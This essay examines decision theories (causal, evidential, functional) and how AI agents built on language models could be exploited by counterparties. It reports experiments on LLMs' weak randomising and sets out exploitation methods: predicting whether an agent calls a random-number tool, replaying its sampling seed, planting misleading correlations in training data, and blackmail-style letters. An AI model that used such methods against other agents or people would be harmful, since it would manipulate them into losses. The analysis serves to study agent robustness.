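*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) gave models random suggestions so that they didn't have to produce randomness themselves. In the game, two players each have seven horses of different speeds. Each player enters one horse per race and uses each horse only once. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every race, the software privately suggested a randomly chosen horse to each model, which could race that horse or pick its own.

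Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. When given that hint, the stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) tended to follow the suggestions against each other. Against the weaker models, they dropped the random suggestions and exploited patterns in their opponents' play. A prompt that retold an old Chinese story about winning horse races by cunning sometimes led even strong models to use deterministic strategies. In one game, o4-mini guessed that random play was the equilibrium but later rejected the idea.

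More recent models have a similar weakness. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models in a version of matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each pick one of two actions. Row wins if the choices match, and Column wins if they differ. Foster raised Row's prize for matching on one action, called Top, to as much as eight times the base prize.

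In equilibrium, Row should choose Top exactly half the time even when the prize for Top grows, because Row's mixture has to leave Column with nothing to exploit and Column's prizes haven't changed. With the largest prize, each of the six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when it reasoned before answering. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 96% of people chose Top.

Foster read a random sample of the models' replies, including 16 from Gemma 4, 12 from Qwen3.8 and 20 from Haiku playing as Column. In all of these replies, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and went on, "But since I have to pick one". So these models know the theory but go wrong in applying it. They use the probabilities as a reason to favour one option, or treat them as a tie and choose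 on other grounds.

### Producing a random choice in text

Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent, in which the prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, such as two thirds and one third, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

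When asked for even odds, Haiku chose the letter named in the instruction 63% of the time and Luna chose it 84%. Gemini averaged 51%, but only because it chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when the prompt listed it second.

These figures would greatly affect the seller's profit in the Adversarial Offer. If a buyer tries to choose evenly between the boxes but splits 84 to 16, a seller who always predicts the box the buyer chooses more often makes an average of $1 − 0.16 × $3 = $0.52 per sale. Against a buyer who splits 63 to 37, she would lose an average of 11 cents per sale if she used $3 to fill the boxes, but make about 19 cents if she used $2.20.

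Letting the models see their previous choices made their totals more even without making them unpredictable. With even odds, five of Foster's six models switched letters between consecutive decisions at least 80% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A seller who remembers the last purchase could predict that the buyer will choose the other box next.

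The largest current models also tend to repeat themselves. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new card games with betting and solved some of them exactly. They gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium requires randomising. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. Claude Fable 5.1's answers were also some way from the equilibrium mixture, while those of the older GPT-5.4 were close enough that they could be mistaken for it.

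GPT-6 Astra's habit does it little harm in those games. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an ideal opponent could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from it, compared with 0.13 from the weakest models. One likely reason, which doesn't apply to a buyer facing two boxes, is that players hold cards their opponents can't see. This makes their bets hard to predict even if they always play the same hand the same way.

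Better prompts can help a model randomise. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model writes a random string and then applies a fixed rule that turns it into a choice. For example, it might write fifty characters, convert them to numbers, add them up, and buy B1 if the total is odd. Predicting whether a long sum will be odd is much harder than guessing which box a model tends to pick. The method came close to the requested probabilities, although it works best with highly capable models and longer reasoning. However, in one test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed on every probability distribution, and the paper recommends external tools wherever the statistics have to be right.

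Randomness in text has another weakness: the software that draws the tokens can repeat its draws if it starts from the same number, or seed. This happened by accident in the card games, where calls to Google's models used a fixed seed and all ten answers were the same. A seller who could run the buyer's model with the buyer's seed might reproduce its random string along with the rest of its output.

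### Calling a random-number tool

An external tool solves most of these problems if the model uses it. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, the three commercial models called it every time. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, Luna's from 18.7 to 2.7 and Gemini's from 15.5 to 3.0. Perfect randomising would produce an error of about 2.5 points in a sample of that size.

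In matching pennies, where the prompt mentioned the tool but didn't say the choice should be random, the models differed widely in how often they called it. Haiku called the tool in nearly every decision, and Luna called it in 85% of decisions with the two larger prizes. Foster found no reliable way for an opponent to profit from either model. Gemini called it every time with the smallest prize, when the game was symmetrical, but only 38% of the time with the largest. Gemma 4 went from 98% with the smallest prize to 7% with the larger two. An informed opponent could earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Gemini and the three open-weight models.

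Even when nobody can predict the random number, a counterparty may be able to predict whether the agent will ask for one. She can try an offer on the same model beforehand and count how often it calls the random-number tool. She may also be able to discourage those calls by putting a much larger prize in one box than in the other, since Gemini and Gemma 4 called the tool less often when the prizes were that unequal.

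The developer could remove this uncertainty by telling the agent to randomise. Where the right probabilities are known, Foster recommends stating them and supplying the tool, and the models followed such instructions very closely. But an agent that always randomises between the boxes will predictably buy one of them. A seller who knows about the instruction can leave both empty and collect a dollar every time, so the agent also needs to know when to buy nothing.

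## How evidential decision theory fares

An evidentialist facing the seller considers how likely a box is to be full *given that he buys it*. If she predicts correctly with probability r, that likelihood is 1 − r. If she puts $F in each box she fills, buying a box is therefore worth (1 − r)F − 1 dollars to him, net of the $1 price. In the original sale this is −$0.25, so he declines both boxes. However many boxes there are, her average gain per sale equals his expected loss, so he declines whenever she expects to profit.

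He also refuses the 20-cent fee in the opt-out version, provided he expects to follow EDT on Tuesday and so to buy nothing.

The evidentialist needs to know how accurate the seller is. If he wrongly thinks she is right only 60% of the time, he expects to gain 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 by paying $1 for a box that may contain $3, so he buys it. Any decision rule can go wrong on false information, but the causalist buys even when he knows her accuracy exactly.

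This supports a fairly general argument for EDT. Suppose an agent's probabilities are accurate and it can refuse a trade and be sure of ending up where it started. EDT then recommends accepting only if agents who accept gain on average, so the counterparty loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer call EDT the obvious candidate for anyone their cases persuade to abandon CDT. They add that other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem also recommend declining the sale.

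The argument assumes that refusing leaves the agent where it started. A counterparty can get around it by making refusal bad news.

### A letter about termites

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a scheme of this kind. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version called XOR Blackmail, named after the logical operation "exactly one of the two".

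A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts whether he would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and he will pay, or the house is infested and he will not. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. If she predicts perfectly, there are four possibilities:

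| | House is sound | House is infested |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Owner would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

An evidentialist who receives the letter knows that he is in one of the two cases where it arrives. If he pays, the house is sound and he loses $1,000. If he refuses, the house is infested and he loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

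A causalist reasons that paying won't remove any termites. If p is his probability that the house is infested, paying is worth −$1,000,000p − $1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000p, so he refuses whatever p is. An agent who follows functional decision theory also refuses.

Among people who get the letter, those who pay end up far richer, as the evidentialist can point out, but only because the sender writes to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. Across all owners, payers and refusers have termites equally often. If 1% of houses are infested, a willingness to pay costs an owner 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and gets him nothing. Before any letter arrives, an owner who follows EDT would therefore give up to $990 to be bound to refuse.

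The scheme works well on a large scale. In EY's post *termite dilemma*, the sender can write to every evidentialist in town whose building is sound. If the town has 1,000 evidentialists and 1% have termites, she sends 990 letters and collects $990,000. Causalists won't pay, so she can truthfully write only to those with termites, who get a useful warning for free.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the target is an AI agent that trades shares. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has its source code sends a similar letter asking for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT pays in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal, at an average cost of $99.6 million. The scandal costs only $0.6 million on average, and paying does nothing to prevent it.

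Yudkowsky and Soares assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, but EDT also recommends paying when the predictor is much less accurate. Suppose the sender predicts both payers and refusers correctly 75% of the time, and 1% of houses have termites. By Bayes' rule, an owner who gets the letter has a 0.3% chance of termites if he pays and a 2.9% chance if he refuses. That difference is worth about $26,000 to him, so he pays the $1,000. EDT recommends paying even at 52% accuracy.

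The sender can't write to every sound house. If the owner thinks she would have written whether or not he was going to pay, his refusal is no evidence of termites, so he keeps his money. He pays only if he believes that a refusal would have changed who got the letter. Owners who always pay never give her a chance to prove this, so she may benefit from sending some of those free warnings to causalists.

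### Paying not to know

Before the letter comes, the homeowner would like to commit to not paying, but he pays once it arrives. An evidentialist changes his mind in the same way when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and it costs him the million. The predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when he sees that both boxes are full. She foresees that an evidentialist would take both, so she nearly always leaves the second box empty.

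An evidentialist would therefore pay to keep the box closed. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes experimenters who will reveal the box's contents unless the agent pays them $1. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that doesn't look takes one box and averages $990,000, while an agent that looks takes both and averages $11,000. The experimenters could charge up to $979,000 for not revealing the contents.

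Paying to avoid true information is odd, because such information is normally worth having or at least harmless. But the agent that pays still ends up richer than a causalist, who takes both boxes either way, and someone else has to supply the million. Isaacs and Levinstein find the payment fairly excusable, since it stops the agent from making a later choice that it already considers a mistake.

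Avoiding information looks worse in the termite case. Suppose the homeowner can get a free inspection from a neighbour before he answers the letter. Once he knew the state of the house, he would have no reason to pay, whatever the inspection found. Accepting the inspection therefore means that he will refuse to pay, and a homeowner who gets the letter and refuses has termites. So EDT advises him to turn down the free inspection and send the $1,000.

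### Bets across a gap in memory

All these schemes need a predictor, but *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a set of bets that guarantees an evidentialist loses money without a predictor being involved.

His bets build on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of having woken on Monday. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say one third, because only one in three awakenings follows heads.

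The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. If she buys every ticket, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss because she expects to make the same choice at every awakening. Buying the awakening tickets would therefore lose her $20 in total after tails and win her only $10 after heads, so she refuses them. Some halfers still rely on this defence, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) argues that CDT is the wrong theory for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

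Rachael Briggs proved that the defence always works if Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In Conitzer's example, her information is slightly different each time. She now wakes on both days, in a coloured room. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells her a $20 ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a $24 ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

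| | Second coin says grey | Second coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | $22 | −$20 |
| First waking ticket | −$24 | $9 |
| Second waking ticket | Not offered | $9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's ticket is a good buy on either theory because it gains $1 on average. If she then wakes in a white room, there is a two-thirds chance that the second coin came up "opposite", as halfers and thirders should both accept. If she buys here, she would surely buy in a black room too, since the rooms differ only in color. Buying therefore wins $18 with probability two thirds and loses $24 with probability one third, for an average gain of $4, so she buys. A causalist counts only the ticket in front of her, which is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, and refuses.

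The evidentialist goes wrong by counting a biased sample of her other purchases. Buying in a black room loses money only if her other room is grey. When she is in a white room, she knows her two rooms are not black and grey, so the only black-room purchases she still considers are profitable ones.

The bookmaker has no secret information, and could sleep and forget alongside her. Beauty can know his whole plan and still lose.

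She doesn't need to lose her memory either. Conitzer replaces her with two people who reason alike and share a bank account. One wakes when the original Beauty would have seen white, and the other when she would have seen black. AI agents can easily be in this position. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that several instances of the same program that lack each other's information can be treated as one forgetful agent.

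Tewolde and colleagues study a version of EDT that would avoid the loss. It treats a choice as evidence only about choices made on exactly the same information, so Beauty values the ticket in the white room at −$2 and refuses it. Under this version, the best plan made in advance always remains a stable choice. Conitzer considers the restriction unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. It would be just as strange for a model to treat its answer to a prompt containing the word "white" as no evidence about its answer to the same prompt with "black".

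Conitzer calls his result a serious blow to EDT, but notes that it doesn't apply when the choice is evidence only about something in the environment, such as a prediction.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which memory loss leads an agent who follows EDT to pay directly for good news. John's captors toss a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't, and otherwise flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red as well. He forgets the first round before the second, and knows that he will make the same choice each time.

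The red light is weaker evidence of torture if he may have rigged it himself. In a version where the two lights differ in brightness, so that the rounds never look identical, his probability of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does, so EDT recommends paying. But people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, so the "why ain't you rich?" objection counts against the evidentialist here.

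### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem, which involves neither a predictor nor a gap in memory. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If people smoke exactly when they have the lesion, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. It therefore recommends refraining to avoid evidence of cancer, even though this does nothing to prevent the disease.

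Eells's reply is known as the tickle defence. The lesion affects the choice by producing a craving, and the agent can feel this "tickle" before she chooses. Suppose 90% of people with her craving have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. Once she has noticed the craving, it *screens off* smoking from the lesion, which means that smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has it. EDT then recommends smoking because it is worth $1,000 more.

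Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply and recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They also point out that evidentialists wouldn't smoke if they believed the statistics, so a population of them would show no correlation between smoking and the lesion. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) concludes that the lesion would have no effect on smoking if everybody followed EDT or CDT, assuming that the lesion doesn't alter their beliefs or decision rule.

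The tickle defence is much weaker for an agent that can't inspect its own workings. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes an exception for agents that lack a good enough model of themselves. With the payoffs above, that model has to be very good. Before introspection, smoking raises the agent's probability of cancer by 98 percentage points. If introspection leaves a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points, EDT still recommends refraining, because 0.1% of $1,000,000 is $1,000, which is what smoking is worth.

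Although a language model can read its instructions, it can't look up how training shaped its preferences. A seller might exploit this by offering AI agents a useless security certificate. She truthfully reports that agents who buy it suffer fewer break-ins, because cautious agents tend both to buy certificates and to protect their systems. An agent that can't tell how cautious it is would treat buying one as evidence that it is safe. If it follows EDT and break-ins are harmful enough, it buys, so the seller can exploit it without predicting anything. *Achilles Heels* suggests that an adversary could also plant a misleading correlation in an agent's training data.

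Better introspection doesn't solve XOR Blackmail. Whether the sender sends the letter depends on what the owner will do, and that correlation remains even if the owner knows every craving he has. If he is sure that he will pay, he still thinks a refusal would mean termites, so under EDT he should still pay. Yudkowsky and Soares find only one exception, where he gives paying a probability of zero and EDT can't evaluate it. Knowing his own inclinations might help the owner against a fallible sender who predicts from those inclinations alone, but it wouldn't help against one who runs an exact copy of a deterministic agent.

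Relying too much on the tickle defence is also dangerous in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who wrongly thinks he has noticed everything the seller used to predict him will not treat his choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. He will then value the boxes as a causalist does, and buy one.

### What a counterparty needs

The requirements for profiting from each theory are quite different:

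| | CDT: Adversarial Offer | EDT: XOR Blackmail | EDT: Conitzer's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Above 50% with two boxes, or 1/n with n boxes | About 51.3% or more, if 1% of houses have termites | No prediction needed |
| Other private knowledge | None | Whether the house has termites | None |
| What she controls | What goes into the boxes | Who gets the letter | Which bets she offers at each awakening or to each copy |
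| What the agent must believe | At least one box is full | Her letter depends on his answer | It would choose alike in both rooms |
| What she risks | $3 whenever she predicts wrongly | The postage | $1 on average, if the agent buys only Sunday's ticket |

The seller who exploits a causalist creates the whole situation herself and can repeat the sale as often as she likes. The blackmailer depends on a misfortune that the agent already fears. She must know more about it than he does and persuade him that she would have kept quiet if his answer had been different.

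The letter's sender can ask for far more than the seller in the Adversarial Offer. The seller's average gain can't exceed the price of a box, because she gives the buyer at least a chance of a prize. If the letter's sender predicts perfectly, she can charge an evidentialist almost the full cost of the disaster he fears, even if the disaster was very unlikely before her letter arrived.

Conitzer's bookmaker needs the least skill, but his bets work only against an agent that forgets, or against several copies of an agent that share a bank account and can't communicate.

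## Choosing a policy instead of a single act

The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale could have kept his money by planning to buy nothing and sticking to that plan. Four proposals build on this idea, but they differ in how he ranks his plans and in what makes him follow the best one.

*Binding oneself in advance* changes the situation the buyer faces later but leaves his decision rule the same. For example, he might lock away his wallet or sign a contract that fines him for buying a box.

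*Resolute choice* comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person carries out a plan because he adopted it, without a lock or fine to force him, even if he would otherwise now prefer something else. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and plans around it, as the buyer does when he pays Monday's fee.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a modified version of CDT *policy-CDT*. The agent works out which plan CDT would have favoured before the first decision and follows that plan, even if the agent never made one.

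*Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Its follower asks, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The same function can run in several places. Two calculators that add 6288 and 1048 both display 7336, although neither affects the other. An agent and a predictor's accurate model of it are related in the same way, which Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. The formula resembles those of CDT and EDT:

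FDT value of A = Σ P(K if the agent's procedure outputs A) × V(A, K)

When the agent compares two options, the prediction therefore changes along with the act, but the termites in his house do not.

### The proposals in the same trades

A CDT buyer can protect himself from the Adversarial Offer by binding himself to refuse it before the seller makes her prediction, provided she takes this into account. Binding himself is then worth $0, while staying free is worth −$0.25, because he expects to buy a box that she predicted he would buy. Binding himself after she has filled the boxes doesn't help. It can't affect what they contain, so under CDT, binding himself to buy B1 has the same value as buying B1, and he would bind himself to buy whichever box looks better.

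A buyer who follows FDT faces no such deadline. If the seller predicts his choice by modelling his reasoning, he expects to lose $0.25 on any purchase, no matter when she ran the model, so he declines. On Monday he foresees that he will decline, so he keeps his 20 cents.

Policy-CDT does less well. The single sale contains only one decision, so the best plan is the best act, and as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the buyer still buys a box. In the opt-out version, whatever the boxes contain, planning to buy nothing beats planning to pay the fee, so he never pays it and avoids the sure loss. But if he ranks his plans on Monday, when the boxes are already full or empty, some plan to buy a box looks at least 50 cents better than buying nothing. He declines the fee, buys a box on Tuesday, and loses 25 cents on average instead of 20 cents for certain. He settles on buying nothing only if he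 ranks his plans as they looked before Sunday's prediction.

Resolution has the same gap, because it keeps the buyer to a plan without telling him which plan to adopt.

| | Adversarial Offer | With the opt-out | XOR Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, bound before the prediction | Buys nothing | Pays no fee, buys nothing | Refuses |
| Resolute choice | Has no earlier plan to keep | Depends on the plan | Refuses if that was the plan |
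| Policy-CDT, ranking plans just before the first decision | Buys a box | Pays no fee, buys a box | Refuses |
| FDT | Buys nothing | Pays no fee, buys nothing | Refuses |

In XOR Blackmail, a causalist refuses to pay even when choosing a single act instead of a policy. An FDT homeowner refuses because a policy of paying would change the circumstances in which he gets the letter, but not whether he has termites.

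Policy-CDT is more useful in Gallow's three-box game, where a causalist pays $60 to swap whichever box he first asked for. Every plan that includes a swap yields exactly $60 less than asking for the final box at the start, so policy-CDT never swaps. But planning doesn't help with every such problem. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) describes a version of CDT that values present and future acts alike. This version avoids the mistake in Spencer's Two Rooms, where a causalist takes $35 although she could have had a sure $40. Rothfus shows that it still violates Spencer's principle in other cases.

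### Buying the coin, and climbing Olympus

Soares and Levinstein apply FDT to a Death in Damascus problem in which survival is worth $1,000, Death predicts perfectly, and the traveller can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death can't foresee. Death, in effect, runs a copy of the traveller's reasoning. If that reasoning outputs "stay in Damascus" or "go to Aleppo", Death is in the chosen city and the traveller gets $0. If it outputs "buy the coin", Death has to guess, and the traveller gets 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 on average. A traveller who follows FDT therefore buys the coin, whereas a causalist never does.

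EDT also recommends the coin, but Soares and Levinstein think it does so for the wrong reason, because it would give the same weight to a correlation that had nothing to do with anyone modelling the traveller.

Both theories have to give up causal dominance. Soares and Levinstein add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus, which costs $1,001. Anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, so dying on Olympus is worth $500 overall and surviving there is worth −$1. Either city would have been better than the mountain, wherever Death is waiting. An FDT traveller still climbs and gets $500, while a causalist picks a city, dies and gets nothing.

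The best policy may also depend on facts the story leaves out. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* discusses how Death might decide whom to warn. Suppose he warns people only when the warning won't save them, and otherwise takes them without warning. The best policy is then to stay put, because people who flee when warned can be killed by the dangers of either city. But if he spares anyone he can't consistently warn, the best policy is to go somewhere very safe, such as a hospital, whenever warned. Someone with this policy still expects to die once she is warned, but she will have received fewer warnings in her life.

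### A peppermint and a shared bank account

Policy-CDT needs a starting point for its plans, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that choosing one is awkward. Suppose an agent follows whichever plan CDT would have favoured before her first decision. On Thursday she decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. A commitment to one-boxing made before Thursday's decision would have caused the predictor to fill the opaque box, so under policy-CDT she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, and she takes both boxes. Her choice on Saturday therefore depends on whether she was offered a peppermint, even though the predictor ignores the offer.

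The same trick works in the Adversarial Offer. Under policy-CDT, the buyer should buy nothing if someone offers him a peppermint before the seller makes her prediction, and should buy a box otherwise.

Policy-CDT violates the principle McClennen calls *separability*, which says that what an agent should do now shouldn't depend on which decisions she faced earlier or might have faced. A causalist could restore separability by always ranking plans from some very early time, before any predictor made a prediction. But then she would one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and two-boxing there was part of what policy-CDT was supposed to preserve. If she instead always ranks plans from the present, she is back to plain CDT.

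In Oesterheld and Conitzer's other case, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If both follow CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep him out of the sale. It isn't clear what policy-CDT should recommend. If each spouse has a separate policy, he faces a single decision and buys a box, so she still has reason to pay, and the couple is again certain to lose money. If one policy covers them both, we need a reason why it covers her. It can't just be that they reason alike, because then the policy would also cover an accurate model of him in the seller's computer, and policy-CDT would become something like FDT.

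An FDT couple avoids this problem. The wife knows that her husband's reasoning will lead him to decline, so she keeps the money. This matters for AI agents because different instances of a model may answer messages on different days.

### What if the procedure gave a different answer?

FDT has its own difficulty, which is how to evaluate options the agent doesn't choose. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so if it declines the boxes, the claim that it buys B1 is mathematically false. FDT still requires assigning probabilities to what would follow if that claim were true. Soares and Levinstein admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count as linked.

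Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the problem may be fatal. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if we suppose that FDT recommends a choice it doesn't recommend, we can derive that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it holds a round square. The agent must also stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, so its credences no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to this one were different. He suggests that the agent instead suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here".

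William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The calculator computes the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there, but something different if it means "negative". Whether a seller's model runs the buyer's algorithm might similarly depend on how we choose to read its output.

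*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) tries to avoid impossible suppositions. It counts two processes as linked if the agent can relabel the inputs and outputs of one to get those of the other, and can test that the match holds. The two calculators easily meet this condition. The agent starts with the CDT choice and its expected value, then looks for a match that would let it do better. It weights each possible gain by the probability that the match is real, and keeps the CDT choice if it finds nothing better.

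Taken literally, this recipe fails in the Adversarial Offer, though it is a sensible way for an agent to decide whether a seller is running a copy of it. CDT values the better-looking box at $0.50 or more. If the agent discovers that the seller is running an exact copy of it, the best it can do is decline and get $0. Since that is less than $0.50, the agent keeps the CDT choice and buys an empty box. The recipe needs an extra step in which the agent recalculates the value of the CDT choice, assuming the seller really is running a copy of it.

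It can be even harder to say what FDT recommends when there is no predictor. Soares and Levinstein think an agent shouldn't press the button that kills all psychopaths, because being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would choose. But in one version of Murder Lesion, the lesion sometimes overrides the agent's reasoning and otherwise doesn't affect it. When the reasoning does determine the act, its conclusion is no evidence of a lesion, so FDT recommends shooting, even though people who shoot may do worse on average. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that filling in the details differently could change the answer.

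### Walking into a known loss

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and is safe. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, would have put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying that she predicted this. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

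FDT recommends the left-hand box. If your procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. He proposes Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the best one. CDT and EDT both satisfy it here.

FDT's defenders reply by comparing the two policies as they stand before you see the boxes. Going right costs $100, and going left kills you with a probability of one in 10²⁴. Going left is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that we should then judge the agents' policies over all the ways things could have gone.

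*Pragmatic FDT* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal encrypts a company's files only if she predicts that it will pay. A company that never pays will almost never be attacked, but it will lose its files if she wrongly predicts that it will pay. It accepts that risk because the policy usually works. A correspondent of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, similarly suggested that the theory may be a way to turn vaguely described games into precise ones that game theorists could solve by their usual methods.

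Schwarz isn't persuaded. If a blackmailer is already threatening to ruin you unless you pay $1, he thinks you should obviously pay, because it's too late to avoid being blackmailed. One of his readers objected that an FDT agent would never face this threat, since a perfect predictor wouldn't have made it. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer is fallible and so might threaten an FDT agent anyway. He also thinks we should compare theories by how well the people who follow them do in the problems they face, however those problems came about.

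Another reader argued that the person facing the threat can't assume he is the real target. He may be the version of himself that the blackmailer is imagining, in which case refusing prevents the threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. A program has less reason to be sure, because a counterparty may be running it on a trial offer. A program that could tell a trial from a real offer could do even better. In the Adversarial Offer, it could choose B1 in the trial and B2 in the sale, for a profit of $2.

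This defence applies less easily to another of Schwarz's cases. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. This makes his life much worse than a causalist's. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts this verdict and thinks that agents who win would have the children.

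There are less radical ways to get some of FDT's benefits. Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different goals. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would refuse a blackmailer because refusing is what it wants. In the original Adversarial Offer, a buyer would always walk away if his dislike of dealing with predictors outweighed a $2 gain, since no box can earn him more than that. The same dislike would also make him walk away from predictors who meant to give him money.

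MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to characters as well as acts. On this view, betraying a partner is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, the buyer should have become someone who refuses such offers, but buying is still the right act once the seller has filled the boxes. Having that character protects him only if he acts from it instead of working out which act is right.

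*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests a compromise. Decision theory would deal with what is rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would deal with which promises to our past selves we should keep. An agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It then acts as FDT recommends without having to call the choice rational. This makes it easier to imagine someone taking the box with the bomb in it, but it leaves open what the commitment covers.

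### No theory does best everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by how well its followers do. They admit that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as one where a predictor pays only people who decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. They call such problems unfair because the reward depends on how people decide. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what people choose.

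*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows that this restriction isn't enough. Its counterexample applies to any decision theory X. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits taking it. You know this rule and may take one box.

| | What followers of X get | What someone who does the opposite gets |
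|---|---|---|
| X requires the transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| X requires the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |

If X permits either box, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent one does at least as well as any follower of X. Nobody has to predict the chooser or know which theory she follows. The boxes contain the same amounts for everyone, so X's followers can't complain that they had worse options.

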